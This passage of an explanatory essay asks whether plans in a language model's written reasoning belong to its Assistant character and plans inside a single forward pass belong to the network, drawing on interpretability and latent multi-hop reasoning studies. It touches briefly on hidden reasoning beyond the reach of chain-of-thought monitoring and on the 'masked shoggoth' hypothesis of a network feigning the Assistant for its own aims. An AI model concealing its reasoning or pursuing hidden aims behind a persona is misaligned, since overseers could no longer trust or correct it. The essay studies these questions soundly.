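# Written Reasoning and Single-Pass Computation as a Line Between a Character's Planning and a Language Model's

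## Language models, their characters and their two kinds of reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. To produce writing, a program picks a continuation, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The writing usually has a speaker, such as the narrator of a story, a politician giving a speech, or the assistant in ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers call such a speaker a character, a persona or a simulacrum, and many distinguish it from the network that computes its words. This distinction is harder to apply when a model appears to plan.

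In September 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used the puzzle of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. A model asked for only the answer may reply "3 and 7" at once. If it writes first, it may try 5 and 5, see that the sum is right but the product is 25, then try 3 and 7 and check both conditions before answering. The written reply contains a readable search in the voice of somebody working through a problem. The immediate reply shows no search, though something still selected 3 and 7, perhaps memory, since schoolbooks are full of such puzzles. One proposal attributes written planning to the character and unwritten planning to the network, and it is appealing partly because of how these systems work.

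### How the network produces a word

The network reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write its function as a conditional probability distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

which gives, for the n tokens so far, the probability of every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token from this distribution. The program appends the drawn token to the text and the process starts over.

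The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions in the text, then applies a feed-forward step to each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

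To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software stores in a cache the two sets of vectors that attention needs from earlier positions, called keys and values. Earlier computation can therefore influence a later word either through the token it produced, a single readable choice from a fixed vocabulary, or through the cache, which holds keys and values for every layer at every earlier position and which nobody can read by eye.

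The number of layers limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence within a pass. Each layer can build only on results from lower layers, so layer 9 can't use what layer 10 computed. The same limit applies when the model reads from the cache, because a position reading from an earlier one at some layer gets only what the earlier position had computed below that layer. To use a result from the top layer in the lower layers, the model has to write it out as a token.

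Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) concluded in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through text. They measured how long a chain can be without doing so by a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest. These figures do not mean thousands of steps of thought, because each operation is something like adding two numbers, and a single layer uses many of them.

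At the safety research group Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure and gave a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the text adds 60. Doubling the layers adds another 4,920. Open models have become deeper only slowly in recent years, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model above 17,000.

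A single pass can do a vast amount of computation in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones, and planning often needs such steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, the textbook model of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. But that result concerns problems that grow without bound, and a network with 60 layers may still have more than enough layers for a plan of three or four steps.

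Some designs loosen the limit. A looped transformer sends hidden states through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Other designs, such as Meta's COCONUT, feed a hidden state back in as the next input with no token in between, so depth grows with every hidden step. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI had built looping into part of GPT-6 Astra, which came out that September. Raschka thought this highly likely but still unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of OpenAI's previous best models.

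### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is text that a model produces on its way to an answer. It is usually called chain of thought, a name that goes back to Wei and colleagues in 2022. Nye and colleagues had called a similar device a scratchpad in 2021. Hidden computation, or latent reasoning, is any inference the network carries out in its hidden states without writing it down.

The model reads each written step as input, so its next pass starts from the previous result and can use all its layers again. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only a narrow class of problems, those that very shallow parallel circuits can solve. They also proved that with T written steps it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit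 of size T can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds substantial power on sequential problems.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) had three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answer the same questions twice, once under a tight length cap (32 tokens for most tasks) and once with up to 2,048 tokens to write out steps. On GSM8K, school word problems that take two to eight dependent calculations, Qwen-2.5-32B got 39.9% correct under the cap and 93.8% with written steps. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it got 94.5% and 95.2%. Accuracy under the cap fell as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level.

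The comparison is a bit rough because even a short answer takes several passes, and the models may have seen the ARC questions in training, which would make those questions look easier than they are. Writing can also lower scores. On programming tasks, the smallest model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7%. Still, the 39.9% is as interesting as the 93.8%, because the largest model solved that share of the word problems with almost no room to write anything down. Either the network carried out several dependent steps in its hidden states or it found some shortcut.

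A prompt alone can get a language model to write out steps. Reasoning models do this at length because developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever text tends to end in a correct answer. OpenAI has hidden most of this text from users since its first reasoning model, o1. Training on human writing gives its words their ordinary meanings, while reinforcement learning favours text that helps solve the problem, whether or not a person could follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that training on human writing has so far had the stronger influence, but expect that this could change if developers scale up reinforcement learning.

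### The network and the character

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which has no speaker of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a base model helped to write, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what Linda knows and what David wants. The scheme is David's, and the network would have continued just as readily with a David who stepped aside if the earlier text had made that more likely.

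Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and a speaker called the Assistant, and adjust the network until the Assistant's lines are helpful and accurate. A base model can already play this part to some extent if the prompt sets up the dialogue; one early attempt used fourteen sample conversations. The Assistant is a character in a transcript, and may not appear in other kinds of text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as a line in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

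The pseudonymous writer janus had set out this distinction in *Simulators* (2022), with base models such as GPT-3 in mind. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but are not to blame for a wrong answer. Janus argued that the network is likewise a rule for continuing text, and that goals and beliefs belong to the characters in the text. These characters can plan, and they can want opposite things in the same scene. The network will write a villain's plan failing as readily as succeeding. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective.

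Others had suggested that the network is an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that pre-training never samples the model's own text and scores the outcome, so nothing in pre-training teaches the network to steer events. This seems right for base models. But reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which does both, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

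Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as role-playing a character, which lets people use words like "believes" without implying that the network believes anything. They wrote that the simulator itself has no agency. In an example that bears directly on planning, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. They argue that the chatbot never settles on an object and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but nothing had fixed which one. In a footnote, they mention an easy remedy, which is to let the model commit to an object by writing it in an internal monologue that the user does not see. The example dates from 2023 and cannot settle whether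 a newer network might hold such a commitment in its hidden states, which would have to be tested by experiment.

On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT, arguing that a simulator punished in training for playing bad characters will play good ones, and eventually only one. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, present a more careful version called the persona selection model. They propose that networks learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the product behaves. They don't claim the idea is original, and they leave open whether it is complete, including whether the written reasoning belongs to the Assistant.

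Marks and colleagues also describe a range of views on whether the network has any agency of its own, meaning roughly that it has preferences about the future, reasons about the consequences of actions and acts to bring about the outcome it prefers. The "masked shoggoth" view, at one extreme, is that the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for as long as this serves its own inscrutable aims. The "operating system" view, at the other, is that the network runs the Assistant as a simulation engine runs a simulated person, so all the agency is the Assistant's. The "router" view falls in between. On this view, a simple mechanism learned in post-training switches between characters, which can serve an end that no character has, such as keeping users engaged. There could also be something more human-like behind the Assistant, either an actor who plays it and may distort the part,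 or an author whose story has the Assistant go bad in a later chapter. Marks and colleagues count the notebook completion as evidence against strong forms of the shoggoth view, but they think the observations so far do little to decide among the rest.

### What counts as a plan

All of these views benefit from a definition of planning that applies to both networks and people. One workable definition is that a plan is a representation of a future outcome that shapes the present choice.

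Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a testable definition of planning in hidden states. The network must have a representation of a later word or concept that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is" should be "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. If a representation of "accountant" is already active and pushes the network towards "an", the network has planned, though only one word ahead. With "The capital of Texas", a representation of "Austin" may be active early and may well cause "Austin" to appear later, but this does not count as planning because the network would have produced the "is" in between anyway.

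Finding the later word in the hidden states is therefore not enough to show planning. A probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information from hidden states, could forecast many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Probes also pick up information that the network never uses. To show that the network uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes such a test in its definition of planning. Researchers subtract the suspected representation from the hidden state and let the model continue writing. They call it planning only if the very next token changes and so does at least one other token before the target.

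The same test works for written reasoning, with text in place of hidden states. A line such as "try 3 and 7 next" names an outcome, but it is part of a plan only if changing the line would change the answer.

This standard is easy to meet. It requires neither a comparison of alternatives nor a preference about how things turn out, and agency in the sense of Marks and colleagues requires at least the preference. Choosing "an" before "accountant" meets the standard, but hardly anyone would take that as evidence of intentions. A plan in the hidden states may show where the planning took place without showing whether the plan is the network's own or part of its model of a character.

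## The proposal and the arguments for it

The proposal consists of three claims about a model that speaks as a character:

1. A plan in the written reasoning belongs to the character.
2. A plan within a forward pass belongs to the network.
3. Every plan falls on one side only.

Under the proposal, if "try 3 and 7 next" appears in the reasoning text for the two-number puzzle, it is the Assistant's plan. If the model answers at once, any look-ahead behind "3 and 7" belongs to the network, and the Assistant just states the answer.

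The claim that every plan falls on one side only is the riskiest, because a single clear case of a plan shared by the character and the network would refute it. It also leaves a gap, because the cache could carry a plan across many words without the plan appearing in the text or fitting inside one pass. A defender would presumably attribute such a plan to the network, but then "within a forward pass" would have to mean "anywhere in the hidden states".

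The word "belongs" causes more trouble. Ordinarily, a plan belongs to someone if it serves what they want, given what they believe. The lukewarm reference is part of David's plan in this sense, because David wants the job. "The network's plan" could mean that the network wants something too, as on the masked shoggoth view, or only that the planning happens in the network, as a sum is computed in a pocket calculator. The proposal is far easier to defend on the second reading. But on that reading the network could carry out the character's plan, so the claim that every plan belongs to only one of them loses its support. To keep all three claims, a defender needs the first reading, on which the network has aims of its own.

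### A weak and a strong version

On a weak version of the proposal, the text is good evidence of what the character plans, just as a diary usually shows what its writer intends. The writer may lie or leave things out, and the intention would exist without the diary. On a strong version, a plan is the character's because it appears in the text, and the character can't have a plan that doesn't appear there.

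The weak version, which treats the text only as evidence of the character's plans, is modest enough to be plausible, but it gives little support to the rest of the proposal. The character may also have unwritten plans, some of which could be in the hidden states. The strong version rules this out, but it doesn't show that the hidden plans belong to the network, because they might not belong to anyone.

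Fiction is a problem for the strong version. Suppose the story of David and Linda never mentioned that he wanted the job. Many readers would still suspect it from the lukewarm reference and from what he did next. A defender must either deny that David has a plan or accept that a text can contain a plan it never states. The second option seems right, but it changes the line considerably, because a character could then have a plan without any written reasoning, as long as the rest of the text implied one.

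Researchers can test how well written reasoning predicts what a model goes on to do, and the results bear directly on the weak version. No result can refute the strong version if it is adopted as a definition. Experiments can only make that definition look more or less useful, for instance by showing that it separates two plans that are otherwise alike.

### Where the claims come from

No author seems to have defended all three claims together. Two philosophers, Keeling and Street (2026), come closest to the claim about written plans in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They argue that characters emerge between a user and a model as each forms expectations of the other, not inside the network, and that the conversation records the characters' mental states.

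Keeling and Street were answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion. Birch argued that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that ten steps might run in ten different data centres, connected only by a textual record. According to Keeling and Street, he allows that a model might have momentary mental states during single forward passes. So Birch could accept something like the claim about hidden plans, but he denies that there is any lasting character to whom the written plans could belong.

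Keeling and Street's reply relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Roughly, a pattern is real if describing it predicts what happens more efficiently than a full account of the underlying parts, and on Dennett's view a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them gives this advantage. Keeling and Street apply the test to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what comes next from the queen's wishes, but he can predict it at least as well from Roberta's wishes and her ideas about the queen, which also help him predict what Roberta does when she steps out of the role. The test therefore attributes minds to Roberta and Callum but not to the queen. With a chatbot, they argue, there is no unified player behind the character, so the mind should be attributed to the character. They present this as a plausible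 case and leave open whether Dennett's view is true.

This supports the claim that written plans are the character's but weakens the claim that hidden plans are the network's. If the network has no mind, it has no plans in the thick sense. The same conclusion follows from the accounts of janus and of Shanahan and colleagues, who also saw no agency in the network. All of them separate the character from the network, as the proposal does, but in their accounts the network has no goals of its own.

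### Characters as patterns in the text

Readers of *Simulators* have disagreed about what exactly does the simulating. Some took the essay to mean that the network runs an internal model of a person and turns that person's thoughts into words. A better reading is that the simulation is the growing text. Its state is the text so far, and its time step is the addition of one token:

sₜ = (w₁ … wₜ)

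sₜ₊₁ = (w₁ … wₜ, wₜ₊₁), with wₜ₊₁ drawn from P(w | sₜ).

The network supplies the rule that leads from one state to the next, but this implies nothing about how it does so. On this view, characters are patterns in the sequence of states, just as a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a small shape that travels across a grid of cells, is a pattern in a sequence of grids. Nobody would look for the glider in the arithmetic a processor does between grids. If characters are like gliders, a forward pass takes place between two moments of the character's existence, and a plan inside that pass can't be the character's.

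This is probably the best argument for the strong version, but the analogy is too weak to support it. A reading that implies nothing about what happens within a pass can't show that the pass contains no model of the character's thinking. We know the rule for the Game of Life contains no glider because the rule only counts neighbouring cells. But the network is an enormous learned system, and what it contains is an open question that takes experiments to answer.

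There is also a mathematical snag. In an ordinary transformer with fixed weights, the hidden states are themselves a function of the text so far:

hₜ = f(w₁ … wₜ).

Apart from rounding differences between machines, the only randomness is in drawing each token. For a given network, the text therefore determines a hidden plan as fully as it determines a written one. So saying that the character's state "is the text" doesn't exclude the hidden plan. To exclude it, the argument also needs the premise that only what a reader could find in the text counts as part of that state.

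Keeling and Street stress that a character replies in public. If two users both expect it to refuse a request and it complies, both can correct their picture of it from the same reply. One could conclude that a character consists of what all parties to the conversation can see. On that view, a plan must be public to belong to the character, so when users can't see the written reasoning, as is often the case, it belongs to the network along with the hidden states.

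### Shared machinery

Another argument starts from the training data. People write out their thinking in diaries, letters and worked solutions, so a model that writes "let me try 3 and 7" is continuing something a person would do, but no person in the data has attention layers. The same layers also produce David's lines, Linda's lines and the date at the top of the page, so they don't seem to be David's.

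Human mimicry gives the proposal some support. An actor who plays a general may read up on the war and worry about a difficult scene. A writer may solve a puzzle with her own knowledge and then invent a way her detective could have solved it. This work produces the character's words, but it isn't the character's thinking. A network could well do the same, since predicting human text may require many computations that no human writer performs. But if it does, the detective's written deductions are a reconstruction, which makes the text worse evidence of where the solution came from.

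A plan can still have an owner when the machinery that produces it is shared. One processor can run two chess programs against each other, and each program has its own plan to trap the other's queen. People also plan silently, and their silent plans affect what they write. A poet, for example, may choose a rhyme before starting the line. A network that learns to predict poets would benefit from representing that choice, so the hidden plan may be part of its model of the poet. The training data therefore gives no clear reason to attribute all silent planning to the network rather than the character.

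The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to ask whose plan it is without first deciding whether language models have minds. In his terms, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as showing that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Quasi-desires work the same way. This standard is easy to meet, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as saying that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that a flat has a certain shape.

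Chalmers then asks what has the quasi-beliefs in a chat. He rejects the model, because weights on their own don't compute anything, and the hardware, because one machine serves many users and a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a single virtual copy of the model, because a service can switch models partway through without seeming to replace the interlocutor. He settles on the thread, a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before.

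For Chalmers, then, the same model can serve millions of users without their interlocutors sharing one set of quasi-beliefs. His thread includes the computation as well as the transcript, since each link in the series is a running instance while it handles one step. A hidden plan therefore occurs inside the thread. If the behaviour it produces is best interpreted as planning, the plan can still count as the interlocutor's under the definition of quasi-belief, extended to plans, even though it is unwritten.

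But a thread is not quite a character, since a single thread can produce a story in which David and Linda want opposite things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* raises a related case, in which a user tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The conversation history continues, but the character the user was talking to is gone. Attributing a hidden plan to the thread therefore doesn't settle whether the plan is David's, Linda's or something the network needed to write them both.

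The argument also assumes that the model handles all characters the same way, which may not be true after post-training. In a debate recounted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers said that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey asked what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's turn in a transcript and gives his year of birth as 1917. If it is playing Kennedy, it seems odd to say it isn't also playing the Assistant, unless training has made a difference. Lindsey thought whether it had was a question for experiments.

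The essay takes a third position, that training which lets a model act and see the results should favour the Assistant as a self-model. A model that took itself for Kennedy would soon find that it could not telephone his wife or sign a cheque, as Kennedy could, while a model that takes itself for an AI assistant finds the users and working programming tools it expects. If this is right, the network's hidden planning might become tied to the Assistant in a way that it is not tied to Kennedy, and the argument from shared machinery would apply better to base models. The essay offers no experiment, however, and Lindsey's question remains unanswered.

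### What a character can take up again

The third argument is that a character can return only to what is in the text. In twenty questions, for instance, the chatbot could stick to one object if it wrote that object down in a private note.

If a different model takes over halfway through a reply, it can follow a plan written in the text, but it has no access to the first model's hidden states and can only guess at an unwritten plan from the words so far. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* describes a more extreme hypothetical, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take turns token by token. Its author had not tried this but strongly expected the result to be coherent. If so, whatever made the reply coherent would be either in the text or something both models inferred from it.

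Keeling and Street use the same fact in defence of characters. If a user tells the Assistant off for being condescending, and it apologises profusely when it slips again an hour later, the earlier exchange has shaped the later one, whichever machine produced the apology. They compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to the next. But they also require each model to be able to represent the character's psychology and act on it. The text can carry the character only between models that can do this, so even on their account, part of what sustains the character happens in hidden states.

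The argument is also too strong as a claim about ordinary conversations with one model. Later passes read the cache as well as the text, and if the conversation moves to another copy of the same model, that copy can recompute the same hidden states from the words. Even if a hidden plan did vanish after one token, it could still have belonged to someone. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole may have forgotten it by the next corner, but the swerve was still hers. The difficulty of resuming a plan is a good reason to think that long plans need a written record, but it is much weaker evidence about who owns short ones.

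### Five tests

Most of the evidence for or against the proposal will have to come from experiments. These arguments raise five questions, and for each we can say in advance which results would favour the proposal.

1. *Can the two kinds of planning vary separately?* Researchers can edit a plan in the text and see whether the hidden plan changes, then alter the hidden plan and see whether the text changes. The proposal gains support if either can change while the other stays the same, and if each has effects of its own on the answer. If one always fixes the other, it is more natural to speak of a single plan that shows up in two places, which the claim that every plan falls on one side only does not allow. A clean separation would still show only that there are two processes. People's spoken and silent plans can come apart too, without a second person being involved.

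2. *Does a plan keep its owner when the same reasoning moves between text and hidden states?* *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats a language model as a process that produces either an internal reasoning state or an output token. In such a system, a step could in principle happen in one form or the other. The strong version implies that the owner changes with the form. To support it, something else should change as well. For example, the steps might stop depending on the character's beliefs once they are hidden. If the same steps lead to the same mistakes, and a change of character alters them in the same way, the supposed change of owner is only a change of label.

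3. *Can the character report the plan and use it?* A written plan passes easily, since the model can read it back. The proposal predicts that hidden plans will fail. Asked what word it is heading for, the Assistant should be unable to tell, or should guess from the text as an outsider would. A correct answer isn't enough to refute this, because the guess may be a good one. Researchers would have to change the hidden plan, leave the text alone and find that the report changed with it. If some hidden states turn out to be verbalizable in this way, the line between written and unwritten stops matching the line between what the character can and can't tell us. Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious tool in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a "thought logging" system that would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system and list its beliefs, desires and similar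 attitudes over time. It would find unwritten plans without asking the character anything, though somebody would still have to decide whose they were.

4. *Is the text in the character's voice?* The claim that written plans are the character's requires that the reasoning sound like that character and stay within what the character knows and wants. David's private reasoning should be about getting the job. If it is about how to make David convincing, the plan belongs to something more like an author, even though it is in plain writing. Style alone is weak evidence, since an author can also write notes in a character's voice. It would be more telling if the character's ignorance limited the reasoning, so that Linda's plans never relied on what only David knows.

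5. *Does the hidden plan change with the character?* Researchers can give a model the same task under different characters and compare the hidden states. The proposal does best if the look-ahead stays the same, or changes only as much as the wording requires. A hidden plan that followed each character's aims would count against it, though not decisively, because a novelist also plans differently for a villain than for a hero. False beliefs make for a harder test. If Linda wrongly thinks that David is on her side, a hidden plan for her next line might rest on that mistake while the network also represents the truth. Planning from Linda's mistake would be difficult to describe as the network's alone.

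## Multi-step inference inside a single forward pass

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone working this out on paper would write that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each of these lookups a hop. The model writes down neither hop before it answers, so if it does both, it does them in its hidden states. But it might instead have memorised a similar sentence and answered without first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

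### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation behind this answer. Because each neuron in a network tends to take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret, they trained a substitute that imitates the network's feed-forward steps with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as landmarks in central Texas. For the Dallas sentence, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, discarded those with little influence, and grouped the rest by meaning.

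The resulting graph runs from the words of the prompt to the answer:

1. Features for "Dallas", with some help from "state", activate a group of features about Texas.
2. In parallel, features for "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name some capital city.
3. The Texas group and the capital-naming group together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through another group that promotes that word.

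"Dallas" also links directly to "Austin" without going through Texas, so the model uses the two-hop route and a shortcut in parallel. Influence within a pass runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so the Texas features must be in lower layers than the features they activate. The diagrams in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show this order of influence but don't assign the groups of features to particular layers.

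The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing hidden states in the original model. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the capital-naming features barely changed. The model then named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

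They then changed the intermediate step in the Dallas sentence by suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California, which they had identified from a matching sentence about Oakland. The prompt still said "Dallas", but the model now answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Activating features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta" (78%), and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople" (93%). The Byzantine features had to be activated much more strongly, perhaps because an empire fits less naturally where an American state would normally appear.

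The answer therefore depends on the Texas step, since changing that step changes the answer. The step isn't a plan by the definition used so far, because the model isn't working toward the word "Texas". But a plan several moves long needs a chain of such steps, so how long these hidden chains can get matters to the proposal.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. The substitute also leaves out how attention weights are computed. The swap is more convincing than the graph because it changed the original model's output.

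Other researchers have since found the same route in other models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found it in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by studying the model's own neurons instead of training a substitute. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and steering them changed the output. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried 100 questions of this type on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their automated method found the intermediate step in 97 of them, and the researchers found it by hand in two more. Suppressing the step made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the right answer more likely, even on questions the model had been getting wrong.

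### Where hidden steps fail

Earlier evidence for hidden hops was less consistent. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second, and larger models did better only on the first. Biran and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what goes wrong between the hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes this line of work as finding that a model may retrieve the intermediate step correctly but not use it in its higher layers.

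The order of the layers could explain this. If a network looks up the capitals of states around layer 15 but doesn't work out "Texas" until layer 20, it identifies the state too late to look up its capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early studies, copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones improved the answers, as one would expect if timing were the problem.

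But Liu and colleagues also doubt that models work through longer chains one hop at a time. They took questions of up to four hops that Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J-6B answered correctly, copied hidden states from each layer into a separate prompt, and had the model describe their content. On two-hop questions, the steps appeared in the expected order. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the end of the question from about layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate step didn't become readable at the subject's name until between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many associated things at once and the higher layers pick out the one that fits.

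This method could miss an intermediate step that is present in another form. Still, a correct answer to a four-hop question is weak evidence that the model went through four steps, since it may have reached the answer without computing each one.

Testing models on invented facts helps rule out guessing and memorized answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models did well when they could write out the steps. Without writing, they failed if both facts were invented, but could succeed if one was invented and the other was an ordinary fact from pre-training. The reason is unclear, but perhaps a model that has seen a fact in only a few contexts during training can state it when asked but can't use it partway through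 another lookup.

### What models answer without writing

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a different approach in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026). He combined real facts in ways that are unlikely to appear in the training data. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A three-hop question was the state flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, and guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

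Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. When it could reason in writing, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the whole set right.

Meaningless padding raised the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. The numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question, which gives the network more positions to compute at but no more layers. Without the padding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The Gemini figures are also somewhat uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a just under 10% chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

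Progress has been faster than some people expected. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. His harder test question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). With padding, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did in 128 attempts.

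In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, and compared facts that a model had to remember with facts that it could read in the prompt. For the remembered facts, they built chains from Wikidata, an open database, and kept only those in which the model knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37% to 64% of two-hop chains right, but no more than 12% of those with four or more hops.

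The same three models did far better when the prompt stated the facts, even though it used invented names and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three got at least 94% right on chains of up to three hops. Kimi still got 81% right at four hops and 29% at six. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from retrieving facts from memory at the right moment, and less from the number of hops.

Two-step inference can still be hard when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three models named a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Unlike the chains, this task also requires the model to rule out points that can be reached in one hop.

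Models of moderate size may not learn even simple hidden hops. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then tested them on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a two-hop question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The best reached about 50%, and only when the prompt contained no background text. Larger models with more training may well do better, as the results for Gemini and Kimi suggest.

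These tests count hops, but difficulty can also be measured by how long a problem would take a person. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, from December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve half of the maths problems that would take a typical entrant in AIME, an American school competition, 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, it would pass seven minutes by autumn 2026. Greenblatt had no timings from real contestants and asked Opus 4.5 to estimate them, so the 3.5-minute figure is less certain than the doubling rate. A problem that takes a person several minutes also doesn't necessarily need a long chain of hidden steps, because the network can do in parallel what a person does in sequence.

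### How deep a hidden search can go

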